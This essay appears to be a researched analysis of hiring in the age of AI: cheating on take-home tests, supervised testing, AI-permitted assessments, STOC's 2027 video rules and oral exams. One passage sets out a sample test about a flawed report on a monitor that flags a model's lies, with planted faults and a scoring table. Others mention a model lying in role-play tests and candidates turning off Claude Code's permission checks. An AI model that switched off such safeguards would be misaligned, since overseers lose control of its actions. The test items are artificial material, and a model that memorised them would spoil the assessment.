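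The evidence on live video supervision is better. A US government organisation switched between office and remote assessments during the pandemic, and candidates could not choose between them. Campion and colleagues compared 902 remote candidates with 891 on site, for 19 professional jobs, between September 2019 and July 2022. Each remote candidate had their own supervisor, who checked their driving licence, asked to see the room, and watched the candidate and a shared screen throughout. Candidates had an hour for an ability test and 45 minutes to write a memo about a workplace problem. Two assessors then interviewed them for an hour.

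After adjusting for the mix of jobs, remote and on-site candidates did equally well on the ability test and the memo. Remote candidates scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the interview. Overall, 67% of remote candidates passed, compared with 62% of on-site candidates.

The interview result is a reason not to treat every gap in scores as evidence of cheating. The gap in the interviews was about as large as the average gap in the meta-analysis, even though two assessors were present and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Candidates may have been more relaxed at home, or assessors may have been more lenient. Whatever the reason, an employer should probably assess everyone competing for the same job in the same way.

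The equal scores on the other two tests are reassuring about fairness but only indirect evidence that supervision prevented cheating. Distractions at home could have lowered some scores and offset the gains from a few people cheating. The comparison also does not cover how well successful candidates later did their jobs.

Candidates rated remote and on-site assessments as equally fair, at about 4.4 out of 5, and Campion and colleagues concluded that remote testing did not disadvantage ethnic minority candidates. They did not report separate results for disabled or anxious people. An earlier experiment they cite found that remote supervision reduced cheating but made people feel more negative about the test. Scarfe and colleagues note that exams at home can be easier for people with mental health conditions or other responsibilities, although universities already made alternative arrangements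 for such students.

Remote testing saves distant candidates a journey. Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, argues that it also makes tests more accessible, but he works for PSI, a company that supervises exams. In the government study, the average number of applicants per hiring round fell from 130 to 93 when testing first went remote, then to 64 when it returned to the office. Other effects of the pandemic probably mattered more than the format, so these figures neither support nor undermine his claim.

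Live video requires one supervisor per candidate, which limits how early in a selection process an employer can use it. Supervising all 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 through an hour and 45 minutes of tests would have taken MATS about 3,900 hours of staff time, or two people working full time for a year. Supervising only the 189 people whom mentors ranked would have taken about 330 hours.

A candidate can evade remote supervision because the supervisor sees only what the candidate's equipment transmits. Exam rooms are not completely secure either. In November, Ofqual, England's school exams regulator, sent exam boards its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), which also covers the misuse of wearable technology. A supervised score is stronger evidence than an unsupervised one, but it does not prove that the candidate worked alone.

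### What employers suspect and what they can prove

The Institute of Student Employers' annual survey of British graduate recruiters found a new high in misconduct (ISE, 2026). In 2026, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed cases, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common kinds were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), which relies on The Guardian's coverage of the survey, reports that 66% of employers had seen the first and 47% the second.

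The 92% combines suspected and confirmed misconduct, and ISE's summary gives no separate figure for confirmed cases. The rise could therefore come from more cheating, better detection or greater suspicion among recruiters. The survey also counts employers rather than candidates, so an employer with one case counts as much as one with hundreds. If 2.5% of candidates seemed suspicious, an employer that interviewed 100 people would have a 92% chance of meeting at least one suspicious candidate.

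The share of employers who often encounter cheating is a better guide to how common it is. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment* put that share at 15% in 2025, up from 7% a year earlier. In a 2025 survey reported by Prospects Luminate, about one student in ten admitted to using AI in online tests or interviews. The share who cheated may be higher, because people tend to under-report cheating, or lower, because some of these students may have had permission. Still, the survey suggests that most candidates were not cheating, although most employers had begun to worry about it.

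Interviewers who rely on instinct risk suspecting honest candidates. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that his staff usually end a video interview when they detect unauthorised AI. He looks for delays, stock phrases and very formal language, but nervous candidates and those speaking a second language may show the same signs. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 89% of British and Irish employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*).

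Some employers are returning to face-to-face assessment instead. The Australian company hipages replaced its take-homes with in-person tests, according to Human Resources Director's *Fake CVs, flooded inboxes* (2026). Candidates may still use AI, and staff watch how they use it. An in-person interview also lets the employer confirm that the person it is about to hire took the earlier tests. A live remote interview does this less reliably, and a recorded one hardly at all. A safety organisation that gives its staff access to sensitive models or findings has an additional reason to confirm this before making an offer.

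Setting clearer rules costs less than having candidates travel to a supervised test. ISE found that 82% of employers now tell candidates which uses of AI are acceptable, up from 55% in 2025. Clear rules should reduce accidental rule-breaking, and they make a confirmed breach easier to interpret, but they will not stop someone who intends to cheat.

### What supervision costs a research test

Few organisations can supervise a candidate for more than a day, and many sessions last only an hour or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's fourteen-hour programming problem was long enough for a candidate to choose an approach, find that it did not work and try another. In a two-hour session, a candidate may have to stick with the first reasonable idea.

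Psychologists can estimate part of the loss with the Spearman–Brown formula. Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. If a test has reliability *ρ*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), and its validity is proportional to the square root of its reliability. Suppose a ten-hour take-home has a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.5 when everyone is honest. A two-hour supervised test with the same kind of questions would have a reliability of 0.44 and a validity of 0.37. The table shows the expected skill of the applicants, in standard deviations above the average applicant, when an employer selects the top-scoring 5%.

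| Test | Expected skill |
|---|---|
| Ten-hour take-home, nobody cheats | 1.03 |
| Ten-hour take-home, 40% cheat and gain 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Two-hour supervised test | 0.77 |
| Ten-hour take-home, 10% cheat and gain 2.0 | 0.66 |
| Ten-hour take-home, 10% delegate it to a model that beats everyone | 0 |

With these assumptions, the long take-home is better while models help cheats only a little, and worse once a model can do most of the work. The results for Anthropic's engineering task and MATS's test of research taste suggest that models can already do that much in many current take-homes.

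The formula probably understates what a short test loses, because it treats a long task as a series of short ones. An investigation lasting several days includes work that no two-hour session contains, such as noticing on the second day that the first day's best result came from a bug. Other skills fit into a supervised session quite well. In less than an hour, a candidate can look for a fault in a short program, or say which of three results they would not trust and why. MATS's taste test would suit supervision well.

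A closed-book test also removes tools that researchers use every day, including papers, software libraries and language models. It may favour people who remember a library's commands over people who can judge whether an experiment is sound. However, a supervised test can be open-book. Scarfe and colleagues point out that a test's realism and its supervision are separate, and hipages supervises candidates while letting them use AI. An employer then knows which tools each candidate had, though it still has to decide how much of the result to credit to them.

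Employers can also combine the two formats by giving many applicants a long take-home and then testing only the top scorers under supervision. Campion and colleagues list this kind of retest among the standard remedies for cheating. Combining the formats keeps the long task and avoids supervising thousands of people, but applicants who cheat in the first round can still take finalists' places from honest ones.

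A lower score on the retest is also weak evidence of cheating. Suppose two honest attempts correlate at 0.8, and an honest candidate scores two standard deviations above the mean on the take-home. Their expected score on the retest is 1.6, because part of any very high score is luck, and about one in six such candidates would score 1.0 or lower. An employer that treated a fall of one standard deviation as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse them. It would do better to treat the retest as a second measurement and give it more weight than the first, or to ask the candidate to explain how they did the original task.

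## Tests that allow AI: the World Bank's coding assessment and similar designs

Some employers let candidates use language models and try to score what the person adds. The World Bank's Development Impact department, which studies whether development projects work, plans to hire research assistants this way. It used to screen them with a take-home test in R or Stata, which are statistical programming languages. Candidates received a dataset and an assignment and had a set number of hours to return their code and results. In *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*, three World Bank staff members explain that clear, working code used to be reasonable evidence of technical skill, but that in recent rounds they found AI could complete the tasks from start to finish.

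To see how bad the problem was, they gave a past version of the test to several AI tools.

| Tool | Score in R | Score in Stata |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, unable to run its own code | 55.5% | 48.9% |
| Codex, working in a coding environment | 78% | 77% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 81% |

Copilot did about as well as the median applicant, although its Stata code needed a few manual fixes. The other two tools could open the data, run their code, read the errors and try again. The ability to run code removed the protection the department had expected Stata to offer because it is proprietary and has less public code.

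The department did not publish the spread of applicants' scores. If scores were normally distributed with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 15 points, Claude Code would outscore about 97% of applicants. If every applicant submitted the better of their own work and Claude Code's, only about 6% of pairs of applicants would have different scores.

The tools lost marks mainly because they skipped steps that the assignment did not strictly require, such as plotting variables and checking for outliers and missing values. A candidate could probably recover many of these marks by telling the model to take these steps. A Stata expert also found one script needlessly complicated, although it ran correctly and scored 76.6%. Marking candidates down for this would take a lot of expert time, and experts can disagree.

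The World Bank team decided against blocking AI, partly because a ban would be hard to apply fairly and partly because research assistants now need to use these tools well. In the next round, candidates would submit their AI chat transcripts with their code and be scored partly on how they used and corrected the tools. The team calls this approach a hypothesis. In the World Bank's *Hiring Drive for Research Assistants and Field Coordinators* (2026), the department told applicants only that they might have to take a technical test. The department has not reported how the new scoring worked, so its findings concern only the old test.

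### Elicit's interviews with agents

Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching and summarising research, has more experience with tests that allow AI. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a few months of interviews in which candidates used their own computers and any AI tools they liked. Interviewers looked at which requirements candidates tackled first, whether they could explain their decisions, when they stopped to check an assumption, and how well they directed and reviewed the work of AI agents. Elicit still asks candidates not to use AI when discussing their values, product ideas and past system designs, or when solving the basic coding problems it sets for some roles.

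One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent. Before writing any code, the candidate noticed an important omission in the specification and wrote down an assumption to fill it. They did not finish every requirement but could explain each choice. Weaker candidates turned off Claude Code's permission checks and accepted everything it wrote. Elicit was surprised by how few candidates planned first and how many approved long changes they could not have read.

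Elicit does not report whether the people it chose this way did well in the job. Some of its criteria may reflect the company's current habits more than skill. For example, it favours candidates who run several agents at once, but a careful engineer might do equally good work with one.

The company had also written a new take-home in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly solved it on the first attempt. Elicit concluded that an employer that sets tasks just beyond current models will have to rewrite them constantly. It prefers tasks that depend on prioritisation, taste and communication, which it expects to last longer. That may be right, but the MATS applicants flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the top group on a written test of research taste. Much of the value of Elicit's format probably comes from the interviewer, who can see whether the candidate or the model made a decision.

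### Whether a test should match the job

The main argument for allowing AI is that employees use it. Canva's *Yes you can use AI in our interviews* says that almost half of the design company's frontend and backend engineers use an AI coding tool every day, but its interviews used to forbid them. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends allowing AI where the job involves it, and scoring how candidates break down a problem, check and debug the result, and explain and modify it. According to LeadDev, an engineering manager at Meta told a conference that allowing AI had let the company give candidates a full codebase to work in. She was surprised that the assessment criteria hardly changed.

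In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers, and half of them allowed AI in technical interviews. The others mainly wanted to see candidates' basic skills, which one respondent considered necessary for developing good software even with AI. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that they could distinguish a candidate's skill from AI help. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts.

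Companies that sell tests also favour realistic ones. Wouter Durville, who runs the testing company TestGorilla, argued in TechRadar's *Why your best-interviewing AI candidate may not be your best AI hire* that employers must test practical AI skills. His opinion is reasonable, but he has a commercial interest in it, and it is not evidence that such tests predict performance.

The main objection to tests that allow AI is that a shared tool makes candidates perform more alike. If a model narrows the gap between weak and strong candidates, chance has more influence on who comes first. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) measured this narrowing in data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage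 points and Llama by about 16, and the variance in ability between people fell by 59%.

If a test's random error stayed the same, a fall of that size would reduce its reliability from 0.80 to about 0.62. The test would need to be 2.4 times as long to make up for it. Part of the fall occurred because the best participants had little room to improve, so harder questions would probably preserve more of the differences between participants.

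This objection is not enough to justify banning AI from tests. If a model also makes employees perform more alike on the job, it matters less which candidate an employer picks, and a test without AI would exaggerate the differences. But a test is usually much shorter and better defined than the job. A model may do nearly all of a two-hour task but only part of a six-month project, and the test would then hide differences that still matter at work. Allowing the tools used on the job therefore makes a test realistic only if the task is also hard enough to require work from the candidate.

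### Whether people who do well alone do well with a model

Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and with a model. The two abilities correlated at 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). This estimate is imprecise because most participants had answered only three questions alone. Among those who had answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79).

If the correlation between ability without a model and ability with one is 0.34, about 35% of the people in the top fifth without a model would also be in the top fifth with one. If the correlation is 0.64, about 52% would be, compared with 20% if the abilities were unrelated. A test without AI is therefore useful but incomplete evidence about how well someone will work with it. The correlation of 0.64 is probably the better guide, though neither correlation comes from research tasks or current models.

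People who worked well with a model tended to write prompts that took account of the model's knowledge and abilities. This habit predicted people's accuracy when they used the model, but it did not clearly predict their accuracy without it. The relationship was fairly weak, and the researchers could not establish that the habit caused the better results.

The scores of candidates who use a model also depend on how often the model is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older experiment in which people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not ask it questions. Those who saw the advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong, and people varied a good deal in how readily they followed the advice. A test on which the model is always right would reward candidates who accept all its answers, so employers that want to assess judgment have to include questions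 it gets wrong.

### Whether finishing a task means understanding it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and the assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write correct code for both. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster on the coding tasks on average.

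Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, so an employer that checked only whether the code worked would have rated them equally. But their quiz scores varied with how they had used the assistant. The four people who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more skilled or more interested.

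Later results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Finished work is poor evidence of learning, though using AI does not always prevent learning.

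An employer can copy the experiment's design by following an AI-assisted task with a few unaided questions about it, but someone has to supervise the questions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter instructions. These were paid online participants with little at stake, so job applicants may behave differently.

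### What to score

The simplest AI-permitted task scores only the final product. This stops working once few candidates can improve on the model's result, as with Anthropic's take-home. Candidates who can afford better tools may also score higher. Elicit says that its interviews do not use enough AI for cost to matter, but that it would reimburse candidates if they did.

Scoring candidates by how much they improve on the model's unaided score does not change their ranking. If the model scores 60, candidates with final scores of 70 and 80 gain 10 and 20 points, so their order stays the same. The model's score is useful mainly for setting a pass mark.

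Measuring each candidate's gain over their own unaided score would be worse. Riedl and Weidmann's figures imply a correlation of about −0.8 between this gain and unaided ability, because people who did badly alone had the most room to improve. An employer that chose the candidates with the largest gains would mostly choose people who are weak without AI.

The World Bank's plan to score the recorded exchange could show whether a candidate questioned the model's output. But candidates can do the work in another window and submit a tidy conversation. An expert who needs little help may also leave almost nothing to score. More messages are not necessarily a good sign either, since in Riedl and Weidmann's data the model's answers were worse in conversations with more turns, after allowing for their length and other features.

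Transcripts are also hard to score consistently. When people rated how well participants took account of the model's knowledge, a single rater's reliability was only 0.13. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.6 would take about ten raters. Raters would probably agree more about specific actions, such as whether the candidate checked for missing values, so a transcript score should be a count of those actions rather than a general impression.

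Asking candidates to review flawed AI output tests whether they can recognise bad work, and Elicit is considering adding such a task. This doesn't work if a model can find the flaws for them or if experts disagree about whether they are flaws. Candidates also know that something must be wrong, whereas a researcher reading a colleague's results does not. Including some sound work and deducting marks for false alarms reduces this problem.

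Leaving something important out of the specification tests whether candidates notice the gap. Elicit's strong candidate passed such a test. However, a model may notice the gap too, and candidates who hear about the format in advance can ask a model to list every possible ambiguity. Limiting candidates to two or three questions would force them to choose which ambiguities to ask about. The marker should still accept a reasonable assumption that differs from the expected one.

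### An example: reviewing a flawed experiment report

Suppose an alignment team gives candidates an AI-written experiment report with its data and code, 90 minutes, and a current model to help them. The experiment tests a monitor, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that are lies. The monitor was right about 91% of 200 test answers, and the report concludes that it would catch a deployed model deceiving its users. The team has planted three faults:

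- **A contaminated test set.** The data contain 250 scenarios, each in four wordings that lead to the same kind of answer. The code picks 200 of the 1,000 prompts at random for testing, so about 99% of them have another wording in the training data. The monitor may have memorised the scenarios.
- **A missing baseline.** Of the 200 test answers, 170 are honest, so a program that always answered "honest" would be right 85% of the time. The monitor catches only 16 of the 30 lies and wrongly flags four honest answers.
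- **An unsupported conclusion.** The model lied only when its instructions told it to. The data cannot show whether the monitor would detect a model that started deceiving people without instructions.

The monitor also reads only one layer of the model, which is unusual but harmless here. Candidates list up to five problems in order of importance, give evidence for each, rewrite the conclusion and propose one further experiment.

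| What the team scores | Points | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated test set | 5 | Finds the shared scenarios, explains why they inflate accuracy, and retests the monitor on new scenarios |
| Missing baseline | 4 | Calculates the 85% and points out that the monitor misses 14 of 30 lies |
| Unsupported conclusion | 4 | Distinguishes instructed lies from unprompted deception and rewrites the claim to fit the data |
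| Order of importance | 3 | Puts faults that change the conclusion above minor ones |
| Further experiment | 4 | Proposes a test that could prove the new conclusion wrong |
| False alarms | −1 each | Makes none |

The team has to run current models on this test before using it, because the models may earn most of these points without a candidate's help. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that several models, given only a published paper, independently noticed that its test data had leaked into training. The models examined only one paper, but this kind of leak is a standard flaw, described many times in the text models are trained on.

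Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Tampered ML* (2026). They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, typically changing 2% of the text. They showed each pair to a model in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the sounder design both times for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each design separately, which is closer to reviewing a single report, it gave the sounder one a higher score 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They had already removed many pairs that models found easy, so Opus 5 would probably do better on the three faults above.

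The team should prompt the models as well as a good candidate would. In Ebadian and colleagues' tests on harder pairs, models did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told what kind. The team should also run each model several times. If a model finds a fault in 30% of runs, a candidate who runs it five times has an 83% chance of seeing that fault. The candidate still has to recognise the fault among the model's false alarms, which is a skill worth testing.

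If the best model typically scores 13 points, a candidate who scores 13 may have contributed nothing, so the team needs faults that the model misses. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often preferred a flawed design because it was more detailed or followed common practice. The team could therefore replace the contaminated test set with a fault that looks routine. For example, the report could state that the researchers followed standard practice and discarded every answer that two reviewers had labelled differently. Discarding those answers would remove the hardest cases and make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

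Some of the planted faults that models miss are not really faults. When people with graduate training checked a sample of the planted faults, they accepted 93% of those that at least two of three strong models had caught, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. Good faults are also hard to produce in large numbers. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to plant errors in computer science papers. For papers outside machine learning, only 7% of GPT-5's planted errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's passed the study's checks.

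A few experienced colleagues should therefore take the test too, first alone and then with a model. If they don't accept that a planted fault is a real one, the team should remove it. If they cannot beat the model even with its help, the test is unlikely to identify good candidates. Ebadian and colleagues did not measure how well people do unaided, so their results do not show how often an expert would catch what a model misses. One lecturer in Mahmoud and colleagues' survey already runs each assessment through an AI tool and uses it only if the tool fails.

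## Publication records and explaining one's own work: theoretical computer science in 2026

An employer can judge a candidate's finished research instead of setting a test. Universities have long hired theoretical computer scientists this way. These researchers study what computers can and cannot do efficiently, and their papers are mostly proofs, which language models became able to write in 2026. Some alignment work, such as ARC's, is close to this field.

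### Why a list of papers was good evidence

A paper is a very long work sample, and someone with five theory papers had usually spent years choosing problems, abandoning failed approaches and writing proofs that other experts then checked. A person who could not prove a theorem could get a proof only from a co-author. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians, producing theorems was for decades the main measure of achievement in hiring and promotion.

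Publication records were already a flawed measure of skill. In *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), Lance Fortnow, a theorist and former department chair, complains that young researchers were splitting their work into the smallest pieces a conference would accept, and that colleagues counted papers instead of reading them. Theory papers also list authors alphabetically, so a reader cannot tell who had the main idea.

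Language models have made the problem much worse. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs. A correct and important paper may therefore have authors who cannot explain it.

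Models could make an excellent paper much weaker evidence of ability for an employer, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one applicant in ten is an able theorist, and that 40% of able applicants had an excellent paper before 2026, compared with 2% of the others. An applicant with such a paper then had a 69% chance of being able. If models raise the two shares to 60% and 30%, the chance falls to 18%, even though more able applicants have excellent papers.

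### The rules for STOC 2027

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading one in theory. Its programme committee of 99 researchers gives its reasons for the new rules in *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. The committee feared that it would get too many papers to discuss properly, that more would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

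Each author may appear on at most five submissions to the 2027 conference. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, reversing an earlier move to anonymous review. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work and submit finished papers. Public submissions also let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use language models too, but must disclose any substantial use.

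Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing but not an AI-generated presenter. A paper with no video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list had 1,665 just after the deadline on 2 November, though some of those may have dropped out when the videos were due. The total does not show how many papers relied on AI. Nobody knows how many would have been submitted without the cap of five per author, but the cap still allows authors who used to submit one paper to submit three.

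In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, posted on his blog Computational Complexity in September 2026, Fortnow worried that the cap would hurt students whose advisers write many papers, since an adviser who had reached the limit could not be an author on another. He thought the video would check that at least one author understood the paper and discourage people from submitting papers made with a few prompts. He also thought it might disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases.

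STOC's rules only partly address this. The video's production quality does not count, and authors can ask the chair for an exception to any rule. The *Call for Papers* describes the written paper as the primary object of review. But the video instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, "with no consideration of the technical merits of the paper". A reviewer could easily mistake a hard-to-follow accent for a poor explanation.

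The videos also take time to make and watch. Sophie Huiberts, who has made videos for earlier STOC papers, writes in *The STOC Video* (2026) that she spends half a week on a polished one, though STOC would accept a simple recording of a video call. Watching all 1,665 once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, and more if several reviewers watched each one. STOC does not require committee members to watch any, so the videos may work mostly as a deterrent.

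The committee calls the rules experiments, but it changed several things at once and has no comparison group. It could still learn whether the videos help by asking reviewers to record a verdict before and after watching. The organisers of FOCS, the other leading theory conference, have not decided whether to follow. In *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers whether they want a cap, a video and public submissions.

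### Why disclosure is little help in hiring

STOC's disclosure rule might help employers, since a candidate's papers would state what the model did. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that STOC will not hold AI use against a paper. He approves because authors then have no reason to lie, but he cannot see what anyone is supposed to do with the information. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences urgently need detailed, mandatory disclosures to protect the field's integrity.

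Disclosures may well help readers who want to know how a result came about. They are much less useful to a hiring committee, because people lose their reason to be honest when disclosures are used to judge them. Fortnow expects theorists would then word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly. He is not much more hopeful about recommendation letters, many of which now seem to be AI-generated too.

### Three papers and a conversation

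A group of theory faculty has proposed hiring guidelines, which Fortnow quotes and supports. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for example in a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview.

Some hiring committees already limit the number of papers candidates can submit. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has sat on in Europe asked for three, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few publications. Huiberts argues that a three-paper limit removes the incentive to publish in bulk, because a new paper helps only if it is better than the candidate's third best.

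The incentive to produce more papers gets weaker but does not disappear. If each paper's quality is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the best three of six papers average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best three of thirty average 1.7. Someone who can produce five times as many papers of the same average quality therefore gains about one standard deviation. Huiberts' argument works when good papers take a long time to write, which is less true when a model can write them.

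She also argues that candidates cannot submit careless AI work because the committee will read it. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked candidates for one paper and was not sure anyone always read it. Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with an excellent paper that a model wrote, so the second half of the faculty proposal seems more important than the first.

The July 2026 date also favors established researchers, who can submit everything they did before models could do much of the work. Someone who starts a doctorate now will have at most three papers that count. Newcomers to Freelancer.com faced a similar disadvantage once cover letters became less informative.

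People also disagree about which work deserves credit. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit only the parts of a paper that standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as the choice of problem or a decisive observation, even if a person did the rest by hand. Harvard CMSA would value the expertise people gain from finding their own proofs, even when an AI system has produced the same result. It also wants credit for rewriting AI proofs so that people can understand them, and suggests adding explanatory videos to job applications.

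Guo's approach may suit a journal that wants to know what a paper adds. But an employer is hiring a person, and a proof that a model could also have found is still good evidence of skill if the candidate found it unaided. Under subtraction, a paper that impressed a committee in March could also count for nothing by October because a new model had come out. Anthropic's threshold of 1,487 cycles became obsolete in the same way.

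Candidates need to know soon which of these standards will apply. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, urges committees in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* to put their new criteria in this year's job listings. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* explains that its author decided against a postdoctoral job partly because papers were losing their value as a credential.

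### What an explanation can establish

Someone can explain a proof very well without having found it. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture before OpenAI's model proved it. She then studied the model's proof with other experts and with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Within a month she had given two well-received whiteboard talks on it, and Aaronson, who is married to her, thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone.

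An employer who heard those talks would rightly conclude that she is an expert, but could not tell from them who found the proof. A good explanation is therefore evidence of understanding, but only indirect evidence that the candidate can choose a problem or find a new idea. It is also evidence only about the person who gives it. STOC requires only one author to present in the video, so an employer interested in any of the others has to ask them separately.

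Etingof and Gerovitch propose that mathematics departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. A discussion has a large advantage over a recorded talk because the examiner can ask about whatever the candidate skipped.

### How reliable oral examinations are

Medical colleges have studied their oral exams closely. In *Achieving acceptable reliability in oral examinations* (2003), Wass, Wakeford and colleagues analysed the results of 896 doctors who took the British exam for general practitioners. Each doctor had two 20-minute orals with different pairs of examiners. Differences between candidates accounted for 41% of the variation in scores, the content of the questions for 32%, and examiners and other error for 27%. The reliability was 0.65, and Wass and colleagues estimated that four orals would raise it to 0.78.

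Content seems to have mattered at least as much as the examiners, so an employer with an extra hour should probably ask about a second paper rather than add another interviewer to the discussion of the first. Three papers give the employer more to ask about than one.

As with a supervised retest, a worse result in the oral is weak evidence of cheating. If a written assessment has a reliability of 0.8 and an oral has 0.65, and both measure exactly the same skill, honest candidates' scores will correlate at only 0.72.

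Nerves could put some people at a disadvantage in oral assessments. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing (*Oral versus written assessments*, 2012). Students tended to be more nervous about the oral tests but got higher marks in them. The researchers found no sign that any particular group did worse orally, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate disadvantage.

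A candidate's language and background can affect an oral exam in less obvious ways than accent. In *Oral examinations—equal opportunities, ethnicity, and fairness in the MRCGP* (2000), Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues studied recordings of the exam for general practitioners. They argued that examiners switched between personal, professional and institutional questions without making clear what kind of answer they wanted, which could disadvantage candidates from other cultural backgrounds. An employer can reduce the problem by explaining the format beforehand, letting candidates write or draw their answers, and scoring specific points instead of general fluency.

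The main drawback is the staff time required. If two interviewers each spend an hour reading the paper, 45 minutes in the interview and 15 minutes scoring it, each candidate takes four hours. Twenty finalists would take 80 hours, but the 804 applicants who reached MATS's mentors would have taken about 3,200.

An AI examiner would be far cheaper. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025), by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, describes a voice agent that questioned 36 students about their course projects for an average of 25 minutes each. Three language models then graded the transcripts. The exam cost $15, or 42 cents per student. In a survey, 70% of respondents agreed that it tested their real understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam.

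Those results show that the method is affordable, but not whether it selects the right people. Fortnow suggests that an AI interview could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, though he suspects that departments would feel uneasy about leaving this to an AI. An unsupervised candidate could have a second model listen to the questions and suggest answers. For now, AI interviews seem better suited to practice or a first screen than to a final decision.

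### Questions about an alignment paper

DeepMind and other alignment employers asked candidates about past projects before 2023, so the format needs little change. The questions need to change more, because a candidate can now give a model the paper and practise with it for hours.

Suppose a candidate reports in a paper that training a small model on 5,000 documents about honest AI systems cut its rate of lying in role-play tests from 40% to 10%. The candidate compared the trained model with the same model before training, and a second language model judged which answers were lies. The table lists three obvious questions, with follow-ups that are harder to prepare for.

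| Opening question | What a candidate can rehearse | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this baseline? | It isolates the effect of training, though a model trained on unrelated documents would have been a useful addition | Suppose unrelated documents had cut lying to 15%. How would you rewrite your main claim? |
| What result would have changed your mind? | A plausible result, chosen after the fact | Which of your own results did you distrust at the time, and what did you run next? |
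| What breaks if the judge is less accurate on the trained model? | The measured fall in lying could be too large | Suppose the judge catches 90% of the original model's lies but 30% of the trained model's. What is the real fall? |

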